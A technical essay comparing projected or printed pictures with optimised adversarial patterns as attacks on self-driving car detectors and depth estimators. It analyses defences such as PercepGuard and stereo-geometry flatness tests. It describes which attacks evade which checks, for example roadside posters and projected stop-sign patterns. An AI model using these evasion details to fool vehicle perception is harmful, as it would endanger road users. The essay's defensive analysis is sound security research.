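A projected photograph of a pedestrian and a computed pattern of coloured squares can both make a detector report a person who isn't there, but the detector makes a different mistake in each case. Several defences against the computed pattern would do little about the photograph. *That Person Moves Like A Car* (Man, Muller and colleagues, 2023) treats the two as ways to carry out the same attack, and the result may well be the same for a car that brakes in traffic.

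### What counts as an adversarial example

An adversarial example is an input that somebody has altered to make a model give a wrong answer. Let x be an image, y its correct label, f the model and L the loss. The attacker looks for the change δ that solves

maximise L(f(x + δ), y) over all δ in Δ,

where Δ is the set of permitted changes. A common choice of Δ lets each pixel change by at most a small amount. The label y then stays correct, because a person would see the same thing in both images.

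A small change can be effective because the attacker searches for it. Suppose a model's score is a weighted sum of 10,000 pixel values, and every weight is +0.01 or −0.01. Moving each pixel up or down by 0.01 at random typically shifts the score by about 0.01, because most of the changes cancel out. An attacker who knows the weights can make every change shift the score in the same direction, for a total shift of 1. Real networks are more complicated, but for small changes they behave enough like a weighted sum for the same idea to work.

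Someone attacking a car from the roadside can't adjust individual pixels and is limited to what they can print, project or display. Man and colleagues point out that a change small enough to satisfy the usual limit would be almost impossible to produce on a real object, and that nobody inspects a car's video for odd colours. The attacker's pattern also has to work from more than one position, so in *SLAP*, Lovisotto, Turner and colleagues (2021) computed patterns that lower a detector's stop-sign score on average over many simulated backgrounds, angles and sizes.

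A permitted set that wide also contains an ordinary photograph of a pedestrian, which the definition excludes only because nobody searched for it.

### What the model gets wrong

A useful way to distinguish a picture of an object from an adversarial example is to ask what the model got wrong. An image can have one label for what it shows and another for what is physically there, such as "person" and "board" for a poster of a woman. A detector that confidently reports a person in the poster has a low loss under the first label and a high loss under the second. It has recognised the content correctly and is wrong only about what is physically there. When a computed adversarial pattern makes a detector miss a real stop sign, the loss is high under either label, because the image shows a stop sign and one is physically there.

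The table compares typical cases.

| | Plain picture | Adversarial example |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of the model | None | Often full access, sometimes only a similar model or repeated queries |
| Optimisation | None | A search for a pattern that causes the error |
| Transfer between models | Usually good | Ranges from almost none to almost complete |
| What a person sees | The depicted object, and usually the surface it is on | The original object, perhaps with a strange pattern on it |
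| Viewpoint | Recognisable from many positions, though an exact match for the real scene from only one | Reliable only over the range the attacker prepared for |
| Defences that should help | Evidence of flatness, wrong size or an unlikely setting | Adversarial training, and checks for unusual patterns |

The entry on transfer for plain pictures is based on Levy and colleagues' test, in which seven detectors each accepted at least 71% of the billboard pictures. Optimised patterns transfer much less predictably. In dim light, a pattern that Lovisotto and colleagues computed for the detector Mask R-CNN also hid a stop sign from YOLOv3 in 98.7% of video frames, but never hid it from Gtsrb-CNN, a model that classifies traffic signs. In the brightest light tested, a pattern computed for Mask R-CNN hid the sign from YOLOv3 in only 0.1% of frames.

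### Why adversarial training does not address pictures

In adversarial training, the training program attacks the network while the network learns. It replaces the ordinary loss with the worst loss an attacker could cause:

minimise, over the weights θ, the average of max L(f_θ(x + δ), y) over all δ in Δ.

For each training image, the program searches for a harmful change and then adjusts the weights so that the network gives the original answer anyway.

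Adversarial training can work well against optimised patterns. In dim light, Lovisotto and colleagues' projections hid a stop sign from the sign classifier Gtsrb-CNN in 99.96% of frames and from another classifier, Lisa-CNN, in all of them. Adversarial training cut those rates to 20.23% and 0.06%, and lowered accuracy on ordinary signs by less than half a percentage point. The researchers caution that they did not test an attacker who adapts to the defence, so the real protection is probably weaker.

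Adversarial training changes the image but keeps the label y, which is a problem for posters. The network learns to give the same answer to every image close to a training image. If annotators labelled the posters "person", adversarial training makes that answer harder to change. If they labelled the posters as background, the network could still learn to ignore some of the evidence it needs, such as print dots, a faint screen grid and slightly wrong colours, because these are all small pixel changes. It should still be able to use larger evidence, such as a frame around the figure. This is an inference from the formula, and Lovisotto and colleagues did not test it.

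### Checks for tampering

Man and colleagues directly tested one other defence, a published method for detecting adversarial examples called NIC. It learns which patterns of activity are normal inside a network and flags images that produce abnormal ones. In their test of about 9,000 objects altered with optimised patches and 7,000 altered with ordinary images, NIC could not detect the ordinary images. Their explanation is that an image nobody optimised produces normal activity. NIC was designed for classifying single images, not a car's video, so the comparison is a little unfair, but the explanation would apply to any check of this kind.

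SentiNet finds a small region that determines the model's prediction, pastes it into other images, and flags it if their predicted classes change too. Lovisotto and colleagues' projections evaded this check in at least 93% of frames because they covered the whole sign rather than a small region. A region showing a picture of a person would change the prediction in many images, but so would a region showing a real person, so SentiNet probably could not tell the two apart.

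*AD$^2$* (2026) compares images from overlapping cameras and from successive frames, because adversarial changes often make them disagree. A printed poster appears in every camera that points at it and stays there from frame to frame. A check trained to find disturbances would therefore probably accept the poster, unless it also learned to measure the poster's shape.

### Does the object move like its class?

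In PercepGuard, the defence that Man and colleagues propose, a tracker follows each detected object and records its rectangle in every frame as four numbers, two for position and two for height and width. A small neural network takes these numbers in order and predicts the object's class from them, without using any pixels. For example, a truck that the car is following stays near the centre of the image at a steady size, while a pedestrian on the pavement drifts to one side and grows. If the prediction differs from the detector's class, PercepGuard raises an alarm.

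On ordinary driving video, PercepGuard raised false alarms for 5% of objects. It detected over 99% of optimised patches that weren't designed to evade it, and 86% to 99% of those that were. In a simulator, adding the car's own speed and its speed relative to the object raised detection of the hardest patches to 99%. Man and colleagues say five frames are enough, or 0.17 seconds at 30 frames per second. But they measured this on video with five frames per second, where five frames take about a second.

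In a road test, the team mounted a 40-inch screen on the back of a truck and followed it in a car with a dash-cam. They also used a projector on the car's dashboard. PercepGuard detected 43 of the 45 attacks, including every optimised patch. The two it missed were plain pictures of people on the screen, shown at 2 miles per hour, when a pedestrian could plausibly stay ahead of the car. The published detection rate for those pictures is 83.3%. Two misses at that rate means only 12 cases, so the true rate could be quite different.

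PercepGuard detected the other pictures because they were riding on a truck. It should also detect a face on the back of a moving bus, though perhaps not in a traffic jam. A life-size poster beside the road is harder to detect because its bounding box changes in the same way as that of a person standing there. A stop sign on a billboard poses a similar problem because it is stationary, like a real stop sign.

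An oversized figure might still be detectable from how quickly it grows in the image as the car approaches. A person at 20 metres and a billboard figure twice as tall at 40 metres appear the same height. After the car drives 10 metres, the person has doubled in height in the image, while the billboard figure has grown by only a third. Software that assumes the billboard figure is life-size would calculate that it is moving away at half the car's speed. At 50 km/h that would be 25 km/h, which is too fast for most pedestrians, so a version of PercepGuard that uses the car's speed could detect the inconsistency. Man and colleagues did not test roadside pictures, so both the weakness and this possible remedy are inferences.

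Outside tests were less favourable, although none used plain pictures. *Fight Fire with Fire* (2023) tried PercepGuard on 147 sequences in which an attack made a detector classify cars as pedestrians, and reports an F1 score of 0.781 (the score combines missed attacks and false alarms, and 1 is the best value). *A First Physical-World Trajectory Prediction Attack via LiDAR-induced Deceptions in Autonomous Driving* (2024) found that PercepGuard flagged 4 of 400 scenes in which the attack shifted an object's rectangles slightly. In *FlyTrap* (2025), a study of attacks on cameras that follow a target, PercepGuard flagged an average of 2.8% of attacks in one variant, less than its 5% false alarm rate. These results fit the same limit as the roadside poster, which is that PercepGuard can detect only a mismatch between movement and class.

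It also needs a rectangle to track, so it can't help when a detector misses a wall. Man and colleagues sensibly recommend sending its alarm to the planning software as a warning rather than an instruction to ignore the object, since the software would otherwise ignore one real object in twenty.

*VOGUES* (Muller, Man and colleagues, 2024), a later check by some of the same researchers, looks at an object's parts. According to *FlyTrap*, it uses a network that judges whether a human pose changes plausibly over time. A photograph of a person shows the arms and legs in the right places, but the pose never changes, so such a check might detect a poster of somebody walking but would be less useful against a poster of somebody standing still.

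### Optimised light on real objects

A projector, the equipment used in phantom attacks, can also cast an optimised adversarial pattern onto a real object. Lovisotto and colleagues did this with an office projector and a stop sign. At 120 lux, slightly dimmer than ordinary lighting in their lecture theatre, YOLOv3 missed the sign in every frame and Mask R-CNN missed it in 97.1%. At 600 lux, the figures were 17.8% and 0.4%. On a private road shortly before sunset, the projections hid the sign from both detectors in over 77% of frames. A person would see a discoloured stop sign, so these are adversarial examples even though they consist of projected light.

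The researchers noticed that Mask R-CNN sometimes recognised a stop sign from its octagonal outline alone, or from a faint reflection of the sign in a window, but they did not report how often this happened. Relying on the outline may have helped it ignore the projected colours, but the detector also accepted a reflection as a sign. This suggests that a detector could become easier to fool with pictures as it becomes better at resisting adversarial patterns.

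*Transient Adversarial 3D Projection Attacks on Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (Zhou, Yan and Liu, 2024) extends the method to curved surfaces, using a one-tenth-scale remote-controlled car. It reports success rates of up to 100%, but only at some distances and angles in dim light. The average rates, at 1.5 metres, are lower.

| Light level | YOLOv3 misses, with and without projection | Mask R-CNN misses, with and without projection |
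|---|---|---|
| 100 lux | 59% and 0% | 46% and 26% |
| 200 lux | 31% and 0% | 36% and 30% |
| 500 lux | 23% and 0% | 18% and 25% |

The effect on YOLOv3 is clear. Mask R-CNN often missed the model car even without the projection, and in the brightest light it missed the car less often with the projection on. Zhou and colleagues call Mask R-CNN more resilient, but part of the reason is that there were fewer detections to remove. The experiment also required YOLOv3 to detect a toy as a car before the projection could hide it, which is similar to the mistake that posters cause.

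### Patches that change the estimated distance

Attackers can also optimise patterns against software that estimates distance. A monocular depth estimator works from a single image and relies on what it has learned about similar scenes. A stereo estimator finds the same points in images from two cameras and converts their disparity into distance. Ordinary pictures can also mislead depth networks, but an optimised pattern does not have to depict anything.

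In *Projection-based Adversarial Attack using Physics-in-the-Loop Optimization for Monocular Depth Estimation*, Kusakabe, Hirose and colleagues (2025) made parts of objects vanish from the estimated scene by projecting computed patterns of light onto them. *Scratched Lenses, Shifted Depth* (2026) describes earlier work in which a printed patch on a vehicle caused average depth errors of more than six metres. It also describes a patch that manipulates perspective and so is both an optimised pattern and close to a misleading picture.

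Stereo systems are harder to attack because a physical patch has to appear in both cameras at positions that match its real distance. Some earlier attacks avoided this constraint by changing the left and right images separately, which no printed object can do. *DepthVanish* (2025) reports that one earlier attack failed against a stereo network and a commercial depth camera when its pattern was applied to a physical patch.

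In *Pixel-Optimization-Free Patch Attack on Stereo Depth Estimation*, Liu, Kuang and colleagues (2025) tested nine stereo networks under the realistic condition. They optimised patches on 200 pairs of street images and tested them on 200 others. Each patch covered about 9% of the image. The main measure was the share of pixels inside the patch whose disparity was wrong by more than both 3 pixels and 5% of the true value.

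They first adjusted the patches pixel by pixel, with full access to one network, and then tried them on the other eight. Doing this for each of the nine networks gave 72 pairs. Attacks on four different stages of the stereo calculation transferred poorly in 61, 66, 72 and 72 of these pairs. They then searched through about 44,000 combinations of simple visual features, such as colour and texture, without using the networks' internal details. The resulting patterns transferred better, and in low light they caused errors in more than 40% of the patch's pixels, while the pixel-by-pixel patches caused almost none. The team also tested the patterns in a simulator and on a small vehicle with stereo cameras.

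The measure covers only the patch itself, so 40% does not mean that a car would miss 40% of obstacles. *Cheating Stereo Matching in Full-scale* (2025) examines missed obstacles more directly, using surface textures meant to blend an object into its background. In a full driving system, these textures led to missed obstacles and faulty planned paths.

### Which distinctions survive

Because of the mixed cases, few of the table's distinctions work as strict tests. Liu and colleagues' patterns required no knowledge of a network's internal details and still transferred, as a plain picture usually does. A projector can show either an image of a pedestrian or a meaningless pattern. Optimisation is also a matter of degree, since an attacker who tries ten posters and keeps the most convincing one has done a small search.

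A picture of an object and an adversarial example still differ in whether the model's answer agrees with what the image shows. A detector that recognised the contents of every frame as well as a person does would resist Lovisotto and colleagues' patterns, because a person can still see the stop sign. It would still accept a sufficiently good poster of a person, because the poster does show a person. Better recognition can therefore solve the problem of adversarial examples without solving the problem of pictures. The perspective patch is a borderline case, since a person judging distance from a single still might make the same mistake as the network.

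An attacker can also combine the two by showing a picture of a pedestrian with an added pattern designed to defeat the software that checks for pictures. Nassi and colleagues tested their own picture check, GhostBusters, against adversarial attacks as well as plain phantoms.

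## What can camera geometry reveal, and at what distance?

Camera geometry can expose a good poster even if better recognition cannot. Two cameras side by side, or one camera on a moving car, record enough to work out where the points of a scene are, and the points of a picture are not where those of the real object would be. This evidence weakens quickly with distance. A typical pair of car cameras could distinguish a wall painted like a road from a real road at up to about 90 metres, but a cardboard pedestrian from a real one only at up to about 17 metres.

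### Two cameras side by side

Mount two identical cameras B metres apart, both pointing straight ahead. B is the baseline. A point Z metres ahead and X metres to the right of the left camera appears at fX/Z in the left image, where f is the focal length in pixels. The same point is only X − B metres to the right of the right camera, so it appears there at f(X − B)/Z. Subtracting one position from the other gives the disparity:

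d = fB / Z.

To tell a picture from an object, software needs to compare distances within a scene. If one point is Z metres away and another is ΔZ metres further, their disparities differ by fB/Z − fB/(Z + ΔZ). When ΔZ is small compared with Z, this is approximately

Δd ≈ fBΔZ / Z².

Doubling the distance therefore cuts the difference to a quarter.

With a focal length of 1,000 pixels and a baseline of 0.3 metres, fB is 300, and an object 30 metres away has a disparity of 10 pixels. At that distance, a person's body, about 0.3 metres deep, differs from a cardboard cut-out with almost no depth by 300 × 0.3 / 30², or 0.1 pixels. A person standing 3 metres in front of a wall is easier to tell from a picture on that wall, because the person has a disparity of 10 pixels and the wall 9.1, whereas a pictured person has the same disparity as the wall. If a wall 30 metres away is painted like a road,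 the part that shows tarmac 100 metres away has a disparity of 10 pixels, while real tarmac at that distance would have 3.

| Distance of the nearest surface | Body or flat cut-out | Person 3 m in front of a wall, or picture on it | Painted wall, or road 100 m away |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 m | 0.4 pixels | 3.3 pixels | 17 pixels |
| 30 m | 0.1 pixels | 0.9 pixels | 7 pixels |
| 60 m | 0.02 pixels | 0.2 pixels | 2 pixels |

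So geometry makes a painted wall easy to recognise as a picture and a cut-out hard, no matter how well either is made. Tests with real walls are needed to show whether a given car does this calculation.

### How finely can software measure disparity?

Software measures a disparity by taking a small window of pixels from one image, sliding it along the same row of the other, and finding the position where the two match best. It then interpolates to estimate that position to a fraction of a pixel. A matching error of ε pixels causes a distance error of about Z²ε/(fB). With the example cameras, a matching error of 0.1 pixels causes a distance error of 0.3 metres at 30 metres, which is the whole depth of a person's body. *Fisheye Stereo Vision* (2026) adds that the distance error is larger towards the edge of the view, because the baseline is effectively shorter for objects off to one side.

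Several measurements suggest that an error of 0.1 pixels is realistic under good conditions. In *Intel RealSense Stereoscopic Depth Cameras*, Keselman, Woodfill and colleagues (2017) pointed a small depth camera at walls and found that the measured points scattered around a fitted plane by 0.05 to 0.08 pixels. In *Stereoscopic Methods for High-Performance Object Detection and Distance Estimation*, Pinggera (2018) measured objects 50 to 160 metres from a car, using long-range radar as the reference, and found that the scatter of the errors was below 0.1 pixels. In *Disparity Error*, NODAR, a company that sells stereo systems, reports test errors of less than 0.1 pixels in good weather and less than 0.3 in bad.

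Matching is less accurate on ordinary images. On Middlebury, a standard set of test photographs, the method that Keselman and colleagues describe had a median error of 0.25 pixels, but only after discarding more than 80% of the pixels. In *3D Visual Illusion Depth Estimation*, Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested stereo networks on printed pictures, paintings on walls and floors, and videos replayed on screens. Five existing networks had average errors of 1.6 to 2.4 pixels, and roughly a quarter of the pixels were off by more than 2. Part of that error may come from the reference data, which the team built from a lower-resolution depth camera, filling the gaps by interpolation. With errors of this size, stereo matching could still detect a painted wall at 30 metres, but could not measure a person's distance from a wall.

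Pinggera got his highest accuracy by combining many measurements into a single distance for each object. *Object-Centric Stereo Ranging for Autonomous Driving* (Huang, 2026) describes a similar system for distant vehicles, which treats everything inside a detection box as one block with one disparity. This works well for comparing a person with the wall behind, which requires only one distance for each. But it cannot distinguish a body from a cut-out, because the averaging removes the differences in depth within the figure.

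Suppose the software needs a difference of 0.3 pixels, three times the typical error, before it acts. The example cameras could then identify a cut-out at up to about 17 metres, a picture on a wall (compared with a person 3 metres in front of it) at up to about 53 metres, and the painted wall at up to about 90 metres. A car travelling at 50 km/h that brakes at 7 metres per second squared needs 14 metres to stop, plus 7 metres for each half second of delay, so it would have to start braking for the cut-out before its cameras could establish that it was cardboard. At 100 km/h the braking distance is about 55 metres, so even at that speed the car would have more than a second to check its measurement of the painted wall before braking.

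### What cameras do cars have?

The assumed baseline of 0.3 metres is reasonable for a pair of cameras behind a windscreen. The stereo camera that Mercedes-Benz introduced in its S-class and E-class in 2013 had a baseline of 22 centimetres and a 50-degree field of view, according to *How Cars Learned to See* (Franke and Gehrig, 2013). If its images were 1,000 pixels wide, its focal length was about 1,070 pixels. Huang gives a baseline of 30 centimetres and a focal length of 2,000 pixels as typical for a truck, in a report that credits the AI tool Cursor as a co-writer. Subaru fits every model with two forward cameras near the rear-view mirror, according to its *EyeSight® Driver Assist Technology*, and that position limits the baseline to tens of centimetres.

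Placing the cameras farther apart helps a great deal. NODAR has published recordings from a test car whose cameras are 1.14 metres apart and have a focal length of about 5,277 pixels, which makes fB 20 times as large as in the example.

| Cameras | fB | Body or cut-out at 30 m | Person or picture on a wall | Painted wall or road |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example | 300 | 0.1 pixels | 0.9 pixels | 7 pixels |
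| Mercedes-Benz, 2013 (assumed image width) | 236 | 0.08 pixels | 0.7 pixels | 5.5 pixels |
| Truck, as described by Huang | 600 | 0.2 pixels | 1.8 pixels | 14 pixels |
| NODAR test car | 6,016 | 2 pixels | 18 pixels | 140 pixels |

With the test car's cameras, even the cut-out should be detectable at 30 metres, but such cameras are hard to keep aligned. If one camera in the worked example turns by a ten-thousandth of a radian, every disparity changes by 0.1 pixels. A turn that small would move one end of a 30-centimetre bar by 0.03 millimetres. Franke and Gehrig note that car cameras vibrate, go through strong temperature changes and are heated by sunlight through the windscreen, so the software has to recalibrate them for the whole life of the car. *See far with TPNET* (2018) cites a comparison by Pinggera and others in which the choice of matching algorithm changed the results by less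 than 1/30 of a pixel, while calibration caused a mean error of 1/10 of a pixel.

Some of this error does no harm here. Pinggera found that turning one camera slightly inwards or outwards adds nearly the same amount to every disparity. This makes the distances wrong, but the added amount cancels when software subtracts a wall's disparity from a person's. Cordes and Broszio show that other errors vary across the image. Those errors cancel only between points that are close together. Cordes and Broszio also note that publishers of stereo datasets usually do not report calibration accuracy, which makes it hard to know whether a dataset could support a test at the 0.1-pixel level.

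### One camera that moves

A car with a single forward camera can compare two frames from the same camera instead. As the car drives straight ahead, the point it is driving towards stays still in the image and everything else moves away from it. A point X metres to the side starts at an offset of x = fX/Z pixels from the direction of travel. After the car has driven T metres, the point is only Z − T metres ahead and its offset is fX/(Z − T). It has therefore shifted by

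xT / (Z − T).

A point 2 metres to the side on a wall 30 metres ahead has an offset of 66.7 pixels. After the car drives 3 metres, the point has shifted by 66.7 × 3 / 27, or 7.4 pixels. Real road 100 metres away at the same place in the image would have shifted by 66.7 × 3 / 97, or 2.1 pixels. The difference of 5.3 pixels is nearly as large as the stereo difference for the same wall, and at 50 km/h the car covers those 3 metres in about a fifth of a second. A cut-out at the same offset is still as hard to tell from a real object as before, because the shifts of the real object's front and back differ by only 0.08 pixels.

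Parallax from forward motion depends on x, a point's distance in the image from the direction of travel. A point exactly in that direction does not shift at all. Five pixels away, the wall shifts by 0.6 pixels and the distant road by 0.15. So when a car drives at a painted wall, the most important part of the image gives almost no parallax, and the software has to rely on the outer parts of the wall. Stereo does not have this problem, because its baseline runs across the direction of travel.

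Driving further helps, since after 10 metres the cut-out's front and back differ by 0.5 pixels. But by then the car has been driving for 0.7 seconds and is 20 metres from the figure.

The formula also assumes a stationary scene. If the surface moves, T must be the distance by which the car has closed in on it. A car following a bus at the same speed does not close in at all, so motion could not have helped with the face on the Sydney bus. Because expansion in the image depends only on the ratio of T to Z, a painted board moving ahead of the car at 70% of the car's speed would expand as slowly as a stationary scene more than three times as far away. Motion shows how soon the car would reach an object, and converting that time to a distance requires knowing how the object is moving.

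Finally, the camera has to stay level, or the software has to correct for its rotation. If the car's nose dips by a tenth of a degree, the whole image moves by 1.7 pixels at this focal length. Rotation shifts neighbouring points by nearly the same amount whatever their distance, so software can estimate and remove it, but the correction adds its own error.

### Testing for a flat surface

To apply these differences to a whole region, software can ask whether all its points could lie on one plane. If they do, a single formula called a homography converts every position (x, y) in one image into its position (x′, y′) in the other:

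x′ = (h₁x + h₂y + h₃) / (h₇x + h₈y + 1)

y′ = (h₄x + h₅y + h₆) / (h₇x + h₈y + 1).

The eight numbers h₁ to h₈ depend on the cameras and the plane. Each matched point gives two equations, so four points (no three of them in a line) are enough to find all eight. If the formula then predicts the remaining points to within the measurement error, the region is consistent with a flat surface. Points on any part of the region that lies in front of the plane will not appear where the formula predicts.

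For two aligned cameras the formula is simpler. The equation of a plane is αX + βY + γZ = δ. Dividing it by Z turns X/Z and Y/Z into image positions and 1/Z into disparity, which leaves

d = ax + by + c.

As Yao and colleagues put it, a plane in space is still a plane when disparity replaces depth, so software can test for flatness without knowing the baseline or focal length. They fit such planes with RANSAC, which repeatedly picks three random points, finds the plane through them, and counts how many other points lie close to it. It keeps the plane with the most nearby points, so a few bad matches do no harm. The team marked the pictures in its training data by hand and used the fitted planes to correct their depth labels, not to find the pictures.

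At 30 metres, a standing person covers about 60 by 17 pixels in the example. The best-fitting plane would run through the middle of the body's 0.1-pixel relief, so no point would lie more than about 0.05 pixels from it. Keselman and colleagues measured at least that much scatter on a wall, so the real person would pass as flat. Averaging over many pixels could reduce random scatter, but it would help less here because neighbouring matches share most of their pixels and make similar mistakes.

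Every object looks flat from far enough away, so a driving system that dismisses flat objects as pictures would dismiss real people at a distance. Clear relief is evidence that an object isn't flat, but a lack of relief is evidence of a picture only where a real object's relief would have been large enough to measure. Otherwise, the test should leave the detection unchanged. Comparing the figure with its surroundings extends the useful range, but not for someone leaning on a wall, who stands out from it by no more than the depth of a body.

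Software can detect the painted wall from the slope of its surface, without recognising that it shows a picture. With a camera 1.5 metres above a level road, the road's disparity is By/1.5, where B is the stereo baseline in metres and y is the number of pixels below the horizon. It falls steadily from 10 pixels at 30 metres to 3 at 100 metres, whereas an upright wall has nearly the same disparity from bottom to top. Pinggera built a detector that makes this kind of comparison for each small patch of a stereo pair, testing whether a road-like plane or an upright plane fits the two images better. It doesn't use a list of object classes. In tests on small obstacles in towns and distant vehicles on motorways, it found obstacles further away than existing methods did, with fewer false alarms. He does not report a test on a painted wall, but the method should label one as an obstacle wherever the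 paint has enough contrast to match between the two images.

The same slope distinguishes a real pedestrian from the one that Nassi and colleagues projected onto a road. If a child one metre tall stands 20 metres away, the feet and the top of the head both have a disparity of 15 pixels. A figure projected to look the same also has its feet 20 metres away, but the top of its head lies on the road 60 metres away and has a disparity of 5 pixels.

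### Movement and blank surfaces

A pedestrian who walks sideways at 1.4 metres per second while the car covers 3 metres moves about 11 pixels in the image, more than the wall shifted in total in the earlier example. With one camera, a homography fitted to the background will not fit the pedestrian, and no single homography will fit the swinging arms and legs. A video of somebody walking would fail to fit in the same way, even though the screen is flat, so software that took the poor fit as evidence of a real person would accept the video too.

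A stereo pair avoids the problem if both cameras take their images at the same instant, which is why Pinggera's test works on moving objects. Franke and Gehrig also use stereo to track individual points over time, estimating each point's 3D position and velocity. They say that 200 milliseconds are enough in practice to recognise a dangerous movement. This could separate a walking pedestrian from the wall behind, though only the difference in depth would distinguish a pedestrian who stands still.

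Stereo matching also has difficulty with surfaces that lack texture, because the matching window fits equally well in many places. Keselman and colleagues solve this by projecting infrared dots onto the scene, but only at short range. Their camera returned at least 95% of the measurements for an indoor white wall only up to about 6 metres. In a painting of a road, the lane markings and kerbs have edges to match, but the sky and smooth tarmac may have little. Stereo networks also fail on glass and mirrors.

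Software can fill blank areas by assuming that most surfaces are smooth. The Mercedes system uses semi-global matching, which penalises abrupt changes in disparity between neighbouring pixels. When Franke and Gehrig compared it with a purely local method on 21,000 traffic situations, a vehicle detector missed 5% of vehicles with the local method and 0.5% with semi-global matching. But assuming smoothness could also flatten the small differences in depth that distinguish a body from a cut-out.

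Two other errors affect shallow relief in particular. Matching methods tend to bias their results towards whole numbers of pixels, which is called pixel locking. They also blur the outlines of objects, because a matching window at the edge contains both object and background, and nearly all of a person only 17 pixels wide is close to an edge. Pinggera found that these two effects caused the largest errors across all the methods he compared, though suitable corrections removed most of those errors.

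### What focus can add

A lens spreads points that are out of focus into small discs. If the lens opening is A metres wide and the lens is focused at distance s, a point at distance Z becomes a disc about

fA × |1/s − 1/Z|

pixels across, where f is again in pixels. This is the stereo formula with the width of the lens in place of the baseline. Light entering the left and right edges of the lens comes from two slightly different viewpoints, so a lens works like a pair of cameras only a few millimetres apart.

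A lens 3 millimetres wide with the same focal length as before has an fA of 3, a hundredth of the stereo value. Focused on the painted wall at 30 metres, it would blur real road at 100 metres by only 0.07 pixels. The blur of a person 3 metres in front of the wall would differ from that of a picture on the wall by about 0.01 pixels. Autofocus can therefore separate an object from its background, as Levy and colleagues observed, only if the object is nearby, the lens is much larger or the focal length is longer. A fixed-focus camera cannot refocus, although it still blurs near objects.

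Focus is more useful at arm's length. If the lens is focused on a nose 40 centimetres away, the ears 10 centimetres further back would be blurred by 1.5 pixels, while in a photograph of the face held at 40 centimetres both would be equally sharp. That difference could help a face recognition system, but a car has to decide while the object is much farther away.

### Why agreement between labels is not evidence

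A simpler check is to run the detector on two images of the same scene and compare the results. In *Failing to Learn*, Ramanagopal, Anderson and colleagues (2017) used this check to find objects that a detector had missed. They used a disparity map to move each box from the right image to its expected place in the left one. If the detector had drawn no matching box there, a second program classified whether this was a genuine miss. They also compared successive frames in the same way. The system was trained only on images from a video game, but it identified misses in real driving images with an average precision of up to 0.94 (1 is perfect).

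The method clearly works for missed objects, but it does not address false positives and could not, for example, reject a poster of a person. A poster looks nearly the same from two cameras 30 centimetres apart, so the detector labels it "person" in both images, just as it would a real person. Because this agreement is equally likely for pictures and people, it does not help tell them apart, however many views agree.

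Disagreement between the two views could even make the error worse. Ramanagopal and colleagues acknowledge that a false detection in only one view can cause their system to raise a false alarm. If the detector boxed a poster in the right image but correctly ignored it in the left, the check could report the poster as a missed person.

The system used the median disparity inside each box to find where the box should go in the other image. It could also have compared the spread of those disparities with the disparities around the box, which would help indicate whether the box contained a picture. A poster can fail a test of whether positions are consistent with a solid person.

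A system that checks both depth and label can still mistake a picture of a person for a real one. In the Mercedes system, a classifier decided whether an object found by stereo was a pedestrian, and Franke and Gehrig report that this independent step significantly reduced false detections. It should reject a lamp post, which is solid but doesn't look like a person. A poster of a person on a wall would pass, because it looks like a person and has a solid surface at the measured distance. To reject the poster, the software would also have to check that the surface is shaped like a person.

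### Objects that are meant to be flat

The flatness test doesn't work for road signs or lane markings, because real ones are flat too. Lines projected onto a road lie in the same plane as real paint, so neither stereo nor parallax can detect the false lines that steered a Tesla towards the oncoming lane. For flat objects, geometry can only measure size and position, and the system needs other knowledge to interpret them.

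Size is the easiest cue to use. Software that assumes a standard width can calculate a sign's distance from its width in the image and compare that with the stereo measurement. *Vision-based Vehicle Speed Estimation* (2021) gives the error of the size-based distance as the distance squared times the pixel error, divided by the focal length times the known width. This is the stereo formula with the known width in place of the baseline. For a sign 0.75 metres wide at 30 metres, an error of one pixel is 1.2 metres, or 4%. A sign printed at twice its normal size on a billboard 30 metres away would appear to be 15 metres away, a mismatch that is easy to detect with stereo. A life-size print would pass this check, and so might a print of slightly the wrong size where the road authority uses signs of several sizes.

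Huang's system already calculates distance from stereo, from apparent size and from the point where an object meets the ground, and compares the results to catch errors. Comparing the ground-based distance with the others could also expose pictures of people. If a figure on a billboard 30 metres away has its feet one metre above the road, they appear 17 pixels below the horizon. A person standing on the road with feet at that point in the image would be 90 metres away. A real person on a raised bank would cause the same mismatch, so the mismatch is a reason to doubt the detection but not enough to dismiss it.

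In many of the remaining cases, the detector has to rely on how and where a sign is mounted. A sign on a post has a gap in depth all around it, unlike the stop sign on the school-bus billboard. A real sign in the back of a maintenance truck is the right size and has a gap around it, but it moves with the truck. A life-size print on a post beside a real junction would pass all of these checks, and most human drivers would also stop for it.

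## Do learned depth estimators and 3D detectors avoid the error?

Software can use geometry to tell a picture from a real object, but training does not force a network to do so. Networks that estimate distance from a single image often make large errors on pictures of objects, while networks that match two images do much better. Camera-only 3D detectors, which locate objects in space, have to work largely like the single-image networks because most directions around a car are visible to only one camera.

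### How a network learns distance from one image

A monocular depth network takes one image and outputs a distance for every pixel. In supervised training, each photograph comes with measured distances, for instance from LiDAR, and the loss is the difference between the network's output and the measurements. Self-supervised training can use pairs of images from two cameras instead. The network estimates disparity from the left image alone, the training program uses that estimate to rebuild the left image from the right one, and the loss is the difference between the rebuilt image and the real one.

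LiDAR and stereo pairs both measure the distance to a poster, whatever the poster shows. Training with either therefore penalises a mistake about the poster, which ordinary class labels may not do. But the trained network gets only one image, so it has to rely on pictorial cues, which are nearly always right in ordinary scenes.

Suppose 1,000 training images look the same at some pixel. In 995 of them the pixel shows road 100 metres away, and in the other five it shows a wall 30 metres away, painted like a road. If the loss is the absolute error, the single prediction that minimises it is 100 metres, and this doesn't change until walls make up half the examples. As with posters in ordinary detection, such rare examples do little to train the network to recognise the signs of a picture.

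Some developers label photographs with the output of an existing network, so the labels themselves can be wrong. Yao and colleagues ran Depth Anything V2, a widely used monocular network, on videos of illusions to estimate depth. They found its output in the illusion regions "completely wrong" and had to correct it.

In 2019 there was little evidence about which cues depth-estimation networks used. In *How do neural networks see depth in single images?*, van Dijk and de Croon (2019) found that MonoDepth, an early network, ignored the apparent size of known obstacles and relied on their vertical position in the image. This is a sensible method on a level road, and it let MonoDepth estimate the distance to kinds of obstacle that were not in its training data. But MonoDepth needed a strong edge where the obstacle met the ground, and it only partly corrected for camera tilt. With a camera 1.5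 metres above the road, half a degree of uncorrected tilt could make an obstacle 30 metres away appear to be 36 metres away.

A wall painted like a road could mislead a network of this kind in two ways. The painted tarmac appears at the same height in the image as real tarmac, and a good painting hides the edge at the foot of the wall.

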